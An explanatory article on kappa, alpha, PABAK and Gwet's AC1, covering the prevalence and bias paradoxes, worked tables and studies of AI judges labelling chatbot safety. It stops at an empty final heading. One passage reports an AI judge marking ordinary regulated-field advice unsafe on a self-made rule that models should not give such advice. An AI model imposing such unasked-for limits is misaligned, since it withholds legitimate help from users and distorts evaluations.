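# Kappa paradoxes and cutoffs: the critique of chance-corrected agreement statistics

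## How agreement between raters is corrected for chance

Chance-corrected agreement statistics measure how much raters who independently label the same items agree beyond what chance would produce. A rater can be a person or an AI model acting as a judge. The best known statistic is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960. It can be low even when raters agree on most items. Suppose two raters read the same 100 replies from a chatbot, mark each one safe or unsafe, and agree on 90. If both mark nearly everything safe, their kappa can be −0.05, which is usually read as slightly worse than guessing. Similarly, two people who checked material for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an AI assistant should apply what it remembers about a user, agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments but got a kappa of −0.010. This section explains why and how agreement is corrected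 for chance, and the next explains how kappa can be so low when agreement is high.

### What raw agreement misses

The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Raw agreement can be high by chance alone. If two raters each label 90% of the replies safe at random, without reading them, they will both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the replies and both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Chance agreement would be 50% if they used the two labels equally often, and 33% if they used three labels equally often.

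A rater who makes no judgment can also agree with another rater as often as a careful one does. Bland (2015), in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, gives an artificial example with 100 subjects. Rater A says yes to 20 of them and no to 80. Rater B also says yes to 20, including 10 of the subjects A picked. Rater C says no to everybody. B and C each agree with A on 80 subjects, but kappa is 0.37 for A and B and 0 for A and C.

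The same weakness makes raw agreement hard to compare across studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI models that grade medical text, collects 13 studies in which the AI judge and human experts agreed on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. Agreement of 83% is good evidence of shared judgment if the two labels are about equally common, but it is roughly what the idle raters above achieved if nine items in ten get the same label. A reader needs the label shares, meaning the share of items each rater puts in each category, to tell these situations apart.

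### The two-by-two table and the common formula

When two raters sort items into two categories, a two-by-two table contains everything needed to calculate an agreement coefficient. The table below shows 100 chatbot replies with evenly balanced labels.

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

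The raters agree on the items in the top-left and bottom-right cells and disagree on the other ten. The totals at the edges give the label shares. Most chance-corrected coefficients then use one formula:

coefficient = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coefficient's numerator is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and its denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. The coefficient is therefore the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved.

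Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products. In the table, raw agreement is (45 + 45) / 100 = 0.90. Each rater calls half of the replies safe, so if they labeled independently at these rates, they would be expected to both say "safe" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the replies and both say "unsafe" on another 0.25, for a chance agreement of 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

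A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed exactly as often as the chance model predicts. Negative values mean they agreed less often than that. Unless agreement is perfect, kappa is lower than raw agreement, and how much lower depends on the label shares. Bland reports real data on 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren who answered "Have you ever smoked a cigarette?" once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. The answers matched for 91.5% of the children, slightly more than in the table above, yet kappa is again 0.80. About 70% of the answers were yes, which raises chance agreement to 0.57 and offsets the higher raw agreement.

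Kappa is undefined when both raters put every item in the same category, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. In *PairPref*, both raters marked all 400 preferences as still valid, so kappa was undefined for that question even though they agreed perfectly.

### Different models of chance

The main coefficients calculate chance agreement, which nobody observes, from different models of what raters would do if they shared no judgment of the items. The coefficient S, from 1954, uses the crudest model, in which every category is equally likely, so chance agreement for two categories is always 0.5. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, equates S with PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. One weakness of S is that a researcher can raise it by adding categories that no rater uses.

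Scott's pi (1955) calculates chance agreement by pooling the two raters' labels, finding each category's share of the pool, and adding the squares of those shares. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's shares separately. The two coefficients are equal when the raters' shares are identical, as in the balanced table. If the shares differ, which is called rater bias, kappa's chance agreement is lower, so kappa is higher than pi.

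The choice between pi and kappa depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe pi's chance term as the probability that any two arbitrary raters would agree, and kappa's as the probability that these particular two would. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argue that kappa is unfit for testing whether other raters could replace the present ones, which is the purpose of a reliability test, because its chance term is based on each rater's own labeling habits. In practice, the two statistics often differ only in the second or third decimal, since raters who agree on most items can't have very different label shares.

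Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, uses the common formula rewritten as one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement. For the balanced table, that form gives 1 − 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.80 again. In alpha, expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ, regardless of which rater gave them. This is Scott's model, except that the second label is drawn from those left after the first. The difference matters only in small samples. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) includes a ten-item example in which two raters match on six items and alpha is 0.095, while pi would be 0.048. For the 100 replies in the balanced table, alpha is 0.801 and pi is 0.800.

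An example from Artstein and Poesio compares the coefficients. Two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One rater labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40, and they agree on 70 of the 100. The alpha row applies Krippendorff's formula to the same counts.

| Coefficient | Source of chance agreement | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Equal shares for every category | 0.500 | 0.400 |
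| Scott's pi | Pooled label shares, squared | 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own label shares, multiplied | 0.540 | 0.348 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pairs drawn from the pool of labels | 0.543 | 0.344 |

Gwet's AC1, a later rival, departs further from these, because its chance agreement shrinks as the labels become more skewed.

In their original form, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi require exactly two raters, both of whom label every item, and they count all disagreements as equally bad. Fleiss's kappa, despite its name, extends Scott's pi to many raters. It averages agreement over all pairs of raters and calculates chance agreement from all raters' pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha also accepts many raters, and it handles missing labels by using the pairs available for each item, which excludes items with only one label. For ordered scales, it weights each disagreement by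 its size, so "mild" against "severe" counts more than "mild" against "moderate".

The weighting can change alpha a great deal. Hayes and Krippendorff had five raters score how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. The raters left 41 of the 200 possible scores blank. Alpha was 0.76 with the scale treated as ordered and 0.48 with the four points treated as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were only one step apart. Both calculations used the same scores, so a reader can't interpret an alpha without knowing which weighting was used. These features are not a decisive reason to prefer alpha today, because Klein's software applies the same extensions to kappa, pi, S and AC1, following a framework by the statistician Kilem Gwet.

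### Agreement is not accuracy

None of these coefficients measures whether the labels are correct. As Artstein and Poesio point out, two witnesses who share a prejudice can give the same false account. Their kappa would be high. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, distinguishes replicability from accuracy. Replicability means that independent raters with the same instructions produce the same labels, and accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard. Researchers usually have no such standard, since having one for every item would make the raters unnecessary, so they test replicability instead.

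If each item has one correct label, two raters who disagree on ten items have made at least ten mistakes between them. They may have made more, since both may be wrong on any number of the items they agree on.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the majority label as the standard. The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and matched the human majority on 90.9% of those. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes would have been right about 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings, because a third of the pairs came from the part of the dataset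 where people disagreed most. But that can hardly account for the whole gap, since how contested each item was explained only 6.8% of the models' overall shortfall against independent voting in Kohli's comparison.

Other studies have found the same dependence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim estimated that ten AI judges supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and found stronger dependence among the more accurate frontier models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A high kappa between two leading AI judges is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than the number alone suggests.

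### Where AI research uses these figures

AI researchers compute these coefficients mainly to check human labellers against each other and AI judges against humans. Preference data are a typical case of the first use. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 independently compared the two reports in each of 5,651 pairs. Raw pairwise agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss's kappa was 0.428, which is "moderate" on a widely used scale. These figures imply a chance agreement of 0.50, the value expected when raters choose the two options equally often.

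Safety labels are usually less balanced. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people marked whether AI replies to harmful requests were unsafe and agreed on 182 of 183, with a kappa of 0.963. The same backward calculation puts chance agreement near 0.85, but kappa stayed high because the raters disagreed only once. After settling the few unresolved cases, the researchers used the human labels as a reference for two AI judges. Against these labels, one judge had six false positives and the other had seven, and each had one false negative.

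Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between human raters, and between human raters and an AI judge, on the same 90 replies in *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. Pairs of human raters agreed on 88.9% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.76. The AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the human raters 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other.

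The pooled figures support that conclusion, but the individual results vary a lot. Each pair of raters shared only 30 replies, and the judge's kappa with one of the six people was 0.43. In a second study of 180 replies, the gap was somewhat wider, with a kappa of 0.73 between humans and 0.65 for the judge. On flattery, humans agreed with each other 90% of the time and the judge agreed with them 70% of the time, so the overall kappa offers little reassurance to someone who wants to use the judge to measure flattery.

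Researchers also compare AI judges with one another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, pairwise kappa and raw agreement together because alpha and kappa can be low on safety questions where nearly every label is "no", even if the judges agree on most items.

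## Why high agreement can give a low kappa

In 1990, the medical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in *High agreement but low kappa*. One appears when most items get the same label, and the other when the raters use the labels at different rates. In both, raw agreement stays fixed, and kappa changes only because the estimate of chance agreement changes.

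### The prevalence paradox

Hertzberg, Xu and Haber (2006), in *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*, reprint the original tables. In each table, two observers judge 100 subjects and agree on 85. In the first, both say yes 40 times and both say no 45 times, with 9 disagreements in one direction and 6 in the other, and kappa is 0.70. In the second, both say yes 80 times and both say no 5 times, with 10 and 5 disagreements, and kappa is 0.32. Chance agreement is 0.50 in the first table, where yes and no are about equally common, and 0.78 in the second, where most ratings are yes. Observed agreement therefore exceeds chance agreement by 35 percentage points in the first table and by 7 in the second.

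Kappa also falls for the chatbot replies from the previous section if unsafe replies become rarer while the raters still agree on 90 of 100.

| Both safe | Only A says safe | Only B says safe | Both unsafe | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.820 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

In the last row, each rater marks five replies unsafe, but they never mark the same one. If both had picked their five at random, they would have shared 0.25 replies on average, so they did slightly worse than guessing on the unsafe label.

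When labels are skewed, each disagreement lowers kappa more, though perfect agreement still gives a kappa of 1 as long as both labels occur. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, mention an example with 100 subjects where changing one data point lowers kappa from 1.0 to 0.66. This happens, for instance, if both raters mark the same two replies unsafe and then one rater changes one of those labels.

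### The bias paradox

Now suppose two raters, A and B, agree on only 60 of 100 replies. They both call 30 replies safe and another 30 unsafe, and the 40 disagreements split 20 each way. Kappa is 0.20. If instead A says safe and B says unsafe in all 40 disagreements, A calls 70 replies safe and B calls 30 safe. Raw agreement is still 60%, but chance agreement drops from 0.50 to 0.42, so kappa rises to 0.31 even though the raters now differ systematically.

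Scott's pi is 0.20 in both cases, because it pools the labels and the pool is half safe and half unsafe either way.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, call this rise in kappa the opposite of what one wants. Hertzberg and colleagues defend it because raters with different habits are less likely to match by luck, so a given amount of agreement is better evidence that they share a judgment. This defence has some merit. With label shares of 70% and 30%, the raters could not have agreed on more than 60 replies, and B never calls a reply safe that A calls unsafe. They may rank the replies in the same order but draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places, which clearer instructions could fix. But a researcher counting unsafe replies would get 30 from one rater and 70 from the other, and for that purpose the higher kappa is misleading. Reporting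 both label shares next to kappa avoids the problem.

### One formula for both

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated the two effects in 1993 with a pair of indices for two-by-two tables. The prevalence index, PI, is the difference between the two agreeing cells as a share of all items. The bias index, BI, is the difference between the two disagreeing cells, also as a share of all items. PABAK, which for two categories is twice the raw agreement minus one, is the value kappa would take if both indices were zero. The three are related by

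kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

The formula is only Cohen's chance term written differently. One rater's share of "safe" labels is (1 + PI + BI)/2 and the other's is (1 + PI − BI)/2, and multiplying out the shares gives a chance agreement of (1 + PI² − BI²)/2. For the 85/5/5/5 table, PABAK is 0.80, PI is 0.80 and BI is 0, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.44. For the one-sided disagreements, PABAK is 0.20, PI is 0 and BI is 0.40, so kappa is 0.36 / 1.16 = 0.31. Removing BI² from the formula gives Scott's pi, which therefore has the full prevalence paradox but not the bias paradox. Despite its name, the prevalence index describes the raters' labels, so it can differ from what the true share of unsafe items would suggest.

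When raters agree on most items, prevalence affects kappa much more than bias does. BI can't exceed the share of disagreements, so at 90% agreement BI² is at most 0.01, while PI² can reach 0.81. Moving all ten disagreements in the 85/5/5/5 table into one cell raises kappa only from 0.44 to 0.46.

The formula also shows that Feinstein and Cicchetti's own illustration of the bias paradox partly reflects the prevalence paradox. Their two tables both have 60% agreement, but kappa is 0.13 for the first (45/15/25/15) and 0.26 for the second (25/35/5/35). Ignoring signs, BI rises from 0.10 to 0.30 between them, but PI also falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The fall in PI alone would have raised kappa from 0.13 to 0.20, about half of the total increase.

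PABAK is meant to remove both effects. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, quotes the standard objection that such an index is "merely a linear transformation" of raw agreement and so corrects for nothing. PABAK is 0.80 for all three tables above with 90% agreement, including the one where the raters never agree on an unsafe reply. If one rater flags 5% of replies and the other calls everything safe without reading, PABAK is 0.90 while kappa is 0. Erdmann and colleagues still favour the index as an option for skewed data, because its zero point is fixed at the lowest agreement possible on the scale and doesn't shift from study to study. That is a fair reason to use PABAK to compare raw agreement across studies, but a high value is not evidence that the raters can recognise the rare category.

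Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another alternative, the B-statistic, which divides the summed squares of the agreeing cells by the summed products of the raters' totals for each label. They prefer it partly because it stays close to raw agreement on skewed tables. But B is 0.80 for the two raters in the previous section who label 90% of replies safe without reading them. Staying close to raw agreement is therefore an advantage only if the low kappa was a mistake.

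### Is the low value a mistake?

One way to find out is to fix how good the raters are and vary only the items. Suppose each rater has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that they flag 95% of the truly unsafe replies, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that they pass 95% of the safe ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, shows that raw agreement then doesn't depend on prevalence at all. Here it is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, whatever the share of unsafe replies. Kappa does depend on it. Bland gives the formula for a prevalence p and a probability q that a rater is correct:

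kappa = p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²]

| Truly unsafe replies | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of one rater's flags that are correct | Share of one rater's flags that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 95% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.905 | 0.61 | 68% | 66% |
| 1% | 0.905 | 0.14 | 16% | 19% |

Gwet argues that this pattern shows kappa estimates chance agreement badly when a trait is very rare or very common. The raters and their skill are the same in every row, but kappa, which is meant to describe them, falls from 0.81 to 0.14.

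But most of the flags in the bottom row are wrong. Among 10,000 replies, 100 are unsafe, and a rater flags 95 of those. The same rater also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 safe replies, so only 16% of the 590 flags are right. A reader could not tell this from the 90.5% agreement, but the low kappa indicates it.

Erdmann and colleagues explain the drop by treating kappa as a measure of reliability, the fraction of the variation in the labels that comes from real differences between the items. They advise against reading it as agreement corrected for chance, since nobody can observe "chance" labelling. If 99% of replies are safe, there is little real variation between them, and a modest error rate accounts for most of the variation in the labels. On this reading, the prevalence paradox is mostly a misunderstanding that comes from treating kappa as a fixed property of the raters, when it also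 depends on the items they rate.

That defence has limits. Erdmann and colleagues themselves recommend against kappa when one category is very rare, partly because kappa then mostly reflects how raters treat the common category. In the 1% row, cutting both raters' specificity by ten points lowers kappa from 0.14 to 0.05, while cutting their sensitivity by ten points lowers it only to 0.12. A safety team usually cares a great deal about missed unsafe replies, but kappa changes little here when raters miss more of them.

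The 0.14 also depends on a false alarm rate of 5%, which is high for a task where most safe replies are obviously safe. With a specificity of 99.9% and the same sensitivity, kappa at 1% prevalence is 0.86. Guggenmoos-Holzmann points out that kappa doesn't mathematically have to be small at extreme prevalence. So skewed labels don't fully explain a low kappa. The raters must also have disagreed often compared with how often they both found the rare category.

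Independent errors are a simplification too, since AI judges tend to share theirs.

Researchers have good reason to enrich test sets with rare cases, because small random samples give imprecise estimates of kappa. A random sample of 100 replies at 1% prevalence contains about one unsafe reply, and in simulations by Erdmann and colleagues the standard error of kappa for the two raters above was 0.13, almost as large as kappa itself. But kappa from an enriched sample reflects that sample's mix of safe and unsafe replies. The same raters would have a kappa of 0.81 on a set where half the replies are unsafe and 0.14 on live traffic where 1% are unsafe.

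Erdmann and colleagues illustrate the danger of applying a kappa to a population with a different prevalence. They use a study from *The Lancet* in which four physicians each examined 24 patients for chest signs. For one sign, kappa was 0.50. They show that a prevalence of 10%, with plausible error rates, would produce that value, and that the same physicians would get 0.10 in a population where 1% of people have the sign. For this reason, they reject Feinstein and Cicchetti's earlier recommendation to use balanced samples. Both positions seem defensible for different purposes. A balanced set is good for comparing two sets of instructions or two judges, because it contains enough rare cases to tell them apart, but it can't show what kappa would be in deployment. If a trusted standard exists, Erdmann and colleagues would skip kappa and estimate sensitivity and specificity directly.

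### Agreement on each category

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy, in a companion paper of 1990, was to calculate agreement separately for each label instead of summarizing it in one number. Category-specific agreement on "unsafe" is twice the number of replies both raters call unsafe, divided by the total number of "unsafe" labels they gave. In the 85/5/5/5 table, it is 10/20 = 0.50 for "unsafe" and 170/180 = 0.94 for "safe". The raters almost always agree on safe replies, but when one flags a reply as unsafe, the other agrees only half the time. In the 90/5/5/0 table, agreement is 0.95 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe".

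The two category-specific figures aren't corrected for chance, but this matters little for a rare label. Raters who flagged 10% of replies at random would have a category-specific agreement of 0.10 on "unsafe", so 0.50 is well above guessing. They would reach 0.90 on "safe", so 0.94 is much less impressive than it looks. The usual chance correction gives (0.50 − 0.10)/0.90 for "unsafe" and (0.944 − 0.90)/0.10 for "safe". Both equal 0.44, which is kappa. The corrected figures always equal kappa when the raters have the same label shares. Kappa is therefore consistent with the two category figures, but only the category figures show where the disagreements matter.

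Category-specific agreement still varies with prevalence (see the last column of the accuracy table), and for a rare label it depends on few items. The 0.50 above is based on just 15 replies, the ones flagged by at least one rater.

### Preference labels and the choice of coding

In preference data, the skew can depend on how the researcher records the labels. In an invented example, two raters compare replies from systems X and Y on 100 prompts. Both prefer X on 91 prompts and Y on one. On four prompts only the first rater prefers Y, and on another four only the second does. Raw agreement is 92%.

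Suppose the researcher codes each choice as "X" or "Y". Each rater chose X 95 times, so chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is 0.16. Now suppose the screen showed the two replies in a random left-right order, the same for both raters, and the researcher codes each choice as "left" or "right" instead. Each rater then uses each label about half the time, so chance agreement is about 0.50 and kappa is about 0.84, even though the raters, replies and choices are the same.

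Coding by position tests whether the raters can pick out the same reply from a pair more reliably than someone who clicks without reading, who would match a careful rater about half the time. Coding by system builds the fact that X usually wins into the chance baseline, so kappa measures whether the raters agree about the exceptions. They don't, since each rater judged Y better on five prompts and only one of those prompts was the same.

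A researcher claiming that X beats Y overall can reasonably report the 0.84, but one using the labels to learn which prompts to send to Y needs the 0.16. The position coding is less convincing if raters can recognise X, for example by its longer answers, because a shared habit of choosing the longer answer would then look like careful reading.

### Two studies of AI judges

Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, encountered the prevalence paradox when they had five AI judges from five developers sort 6,675 prompts by whether each asked for working code or for information. The prompts came from eight existing collections, four of which consist almost entirely of code requests. The table gives Fleiss's kappa for those four and for the three mixed collections large enough to calculate it.

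| Collection | Prompts | Majority label is "code" | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 | 100% | 0.989 | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 100% | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 99.9% | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 160 | 100% | 0.850 | −0.081 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 24% | 0.963 | 0.910 |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | 71% | 0.901 | 0.768 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 39% | 0.839 | 0.664 |

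The judges agreed more often on ASTRA than on Scam2Prompt, yet kappa was about zero for ASTRA and 0.77 for Scam2Prompt. Young and Moody call the four low values uninformative. I agree that they don't show whether the judges can tell code requests from information requests, because these four collections contain almost no information requests. On all eight collections together, kappa was 0.767. Young and Moody also compared the majority labels with those of an earlier panel. Both panels had labelled every prompt in MalwareBench and RMCBench as code, so agreement was 100% and kappa was undefined.

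They propose flagging any case where more than 95% or fewer than 5% of items have the same consensus label, and reporting raw agreement beside kappa or in its place. Reporting both is sensible, but replacing kappa loses information, as RedCode shows. The five judges were unanimous on 100 of its prompts, and exactly one judge dissented on each of the other 60. Judges who assigned "code" labels at random, at the same overall rate, would have agreed 86% of the time, slightly more than the 85% observed, so the raw figure alone is poor evidence that the judges read the prompts in the same way.

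*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* shows both skewed labels and real disagreement. Six AI judges answered six yes/no questions about each chatbot reply, including whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal. The English data had 300 replies to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as assessing someone's credit, and 56 to requests about violence and other overt harms. The researchers also translated everything into five more languages.

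Chance-corrected coefficients become unstable when almost every label is the same. The chatbot almost never refused the 300 advice requests. When judges labeled refusals in six language versions of the same replies, Command-A's labels agreed across languages 99.89% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 99.88%. Yet Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00 for Command-A and 0.86 for Gemini. A single "refused" among Command-A's 1,800 labels would produce both of its figures.

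On the safety question for the same replies, the judges agreed on 74% to 79% of labels, depending on the language, but alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01. The study attributes this kind of result to a dominant label, but that explains only part of it here. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. It matched the other judges only 45% of the time, while the reported averages imply that the other five matched each other about 93% of the time. On overt harms, where the judges had more similar ideas of "safe", agreement was 90% to 92% and alpha was 0.42 to 0.61. Dropping Haiku would raise raw agreement on the advice replies, but alpha might well stay low because the remaining judges call nearly everything safe.

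## Gwet's AC1 and the dispute over what counts as chance

Kappa assumes that raters could have agreed by chance on any item. Gwet's AC1 assumes that they know the answer for some items and guess only on the rest. The two coefficients are equal when both labels are equally common, but can differ by almost 1 when one label is much more common. Which one to believe then depends mostly on whether unsure raters choose either label with equal probability or pick the common one.

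### How AC1 models guessing

In Gwet's model, a rater either knows which of two categories an item belongs to and labels it correctly, or doesn't know and picks a category with even odds. Suppose two raters both know the answer for 80 of 100 replies, and at least one of them guesses on each of the other 20. They agree on all 80 and on about half of the 20, because a coin flip matches any other label half the time. Raw agreement is therefore 90%, and ten of the agreements are due to luck. Gwet removes those ten replies from both the agreements and the total, which leaves 80 real agreements among 90 replies, and defines the true reliability as 80/90, or 0.89.

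A researcher can't see which labels were guesses, so Gwet estimates the rate of guessing from the label shares. If p is the pooled share of one label, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is the variance of the labels divided by the largest variance they could have. It equals 1 when the two labels are equally common and 0 when every item gets the same label. The reasoning is that if a trait is very rare or very common, evenly split labels are a sign that raters are guessing. Half of the guesses produce agreement, so

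chance agreement = 2p(1 − p)

and AC1 puts this into the common formula. With q categories, chance agreement is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the categories, divided by q − 1.

In Gwet's example, two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. Both say yes for 118, only the first says yes for 5, only the second says yes for 2, and they never both say no. Raw agreement is 0.944. Chance agreement under kappa is 0.945, so kappa is −0.02. AC1 uses the pooled share of "yes" labels, 0.972, which gives a chance agreement of 2 × 0.972 × 0.028 = 0.054 and a coefficient of 0.94. Gwet finds the low kappa hard to justify, since these raters look highly reliable. But the raters gave seven "no" labels in total, each to a different person.

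### The simulation and its "true" value

To compare the coefficients, Gwet simulated two raters on samples of 20 to 100 items, with 95% of items in one category and 500 samples for each setting. Both raters guessed on 5% of items in one setting, while in the other, the first rater guessed on 20% and the second on 5%. On average, AC1 was at most about 2% below the true reliability, while kappa was 32% to 60% below it. Holley and Guilford's G, which is the same as PABAK for two categories, was 4% to 12% too low.

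Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, reply that this result is unsurprising, because Gwet defined the true value within the framework he used to derive AC1. Kappa was never meant to estimate that quantity.

The model also makes AC1 less necessary than it seems, because a researcher who accepts the model could calculate reliability directly from raw agreement. If guesses are fair coin flips and all other labels are correct, the true reliability for two categories is always 2 − 1/(raw agreement). Raters who agree on 90% of items therefore have a true reliability of 0.89 whether unsafe replies are common or rare. AC1 is close to that on skewed labels, but it is only 0.80 for the balanced table in the first section, because its formula assumes that someone guessed on every reply when the labels split evenly. Gwet acknowledges that AC1's bias is largest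 when prevalence is near 50%, where it can reach 0.17. A researcher who rejects the model has little reason to trust AC1.

A high "true reliability", like high raw agreement, doesn't mean the rare labels can be trusted. In Gwet's second setting, true reliability is 0.86, but about two thirds of the rare labels from the rater who guesses on 20% of items are wrong. Kappa is about 0.38 in this setting.

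AC1 also varied much less from sample to sample. With 100 items and both raters guessing on 5%, its standard deviation was about 0.03, compared with 0.16 for kappa. Most of this advantage comes from AC1's narrower range. When the labels split about 93% to 7%, as in the simulation, AC1 can't fall below 0.83 however badly the raters do, and its range is about a sixth as wide as kappa's.

### Raters who don't look

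Vach and Gerke's main objection concerns AC1's term for chance agreement, which for two categories is 2p(1 − p). If two raters label independently and each uses one label with probability p, this is the probability that they *disagree*. It equals one minus the chance agreement in Scott's pi, so at a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 rises as labels become more skewed while kappa falls.

Vach and Gerke call it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement. The match between the formulas isn't a decisive objection, since Gwet derived the expression differently and gives it another meaning. A more serious problem is that AC1 gives careless raters high scores. Two raters who each say "safe" 95% of the time without reading the replies agree on 90.5% of them, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.90. If they say "safe" 99% of the time, their AC1 is 0.98.

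The table compares the 90% agreement tables from the previous section with two cases in which each rater calls 90 of 100 replies safe.

| Both safe | Only A says safe | Only B says safe | Both unsafe | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

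The fourth row shows what random labelling would produce at these label shares, an AC1 of 0.78, which most readers would take as a good result. In the last row, the raters disagree as often as their label shares allow, and AC1 is still 0.76.

A defender of AC1 can answer that Gwet's model excludes such raters, because it assumes that raters who guess split their guesses evenly between the labels. A rater who says "safe" 95% of the time must then know the answer to most items. The dispute is mainly about whether this assumption is realistic. It seems reasonable when raters have no idea which answer is more common, but much less so for safety labels. A tired annotator soon learns that nearly everything is safe, and an AI judge may have instructions to flag only clear violations, so the easiest choice for an unsure rater is "safe". If one rater carefully flags 5% of replies and the other calls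 everything safe, AC1 is 0.95.

AC1 has nevertheless become popular. Vach and Gerke counted three citations of Gwet's 2008 paper in 2010 and 160 in 2021, and a letter to a medical journal criticized researchers for using kappa instead of AC1. Vach and Gerke object to treating AC1 as a replacement for kappa, whether by applying kappa's verbal grades to it or by combining the two coefficients in one meta-analysis. They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role, with its own scale for interpretation.

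### What zero should mean

Before the dispute over AC1 had grown, Hayes and Krippendorff set out criteria for a reliability index, two of which are relevant to the dispute. The first is that a value of zero should mean the labels have no statistical relationship to the items. The second is that the index should depend on the categories raters use, not on how many the instructions offer.

AC1 fails the first of these tests, as the random raters show, and it also fails the second. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of items and use two labels equally often, which gives an AC1 of 0.60. If the instructions also list a third label that nobody uses, chance agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and AC1 rises to 0.73. With ten labels listed and eight unused, AC1 is 0.79. Kappa, pi and alpha stay at about 0.60 in all three cases. This matters in AI evaluation, where researchers often add options such as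 "unclear" or "not applicable" that raters rarely choose.

AC1 does well on other criteria. It avoids the bias paradox because it pools the raters' labels and so treats the raters as interchangeable. In the previous section's two tables with 60% agreement, kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.31 when the disagreements all went one way, but AC1 is 0.20 for both tables. Gwet also derived a variance for AC1 that doesn't require independent ratings.

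Cohen's kappa doesn't satisfy Hayes and Krippendorff either. It is zero when two particular raters are statistically independent of each other, a baseline they regard as suitable for measuring correlation but not reliability. Their preferred coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, shares the prevalence paradox, so it doesn't help someone who objects to kappa mainly because of how it behaves with skewed labels.

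### The case for measuring agreement alone

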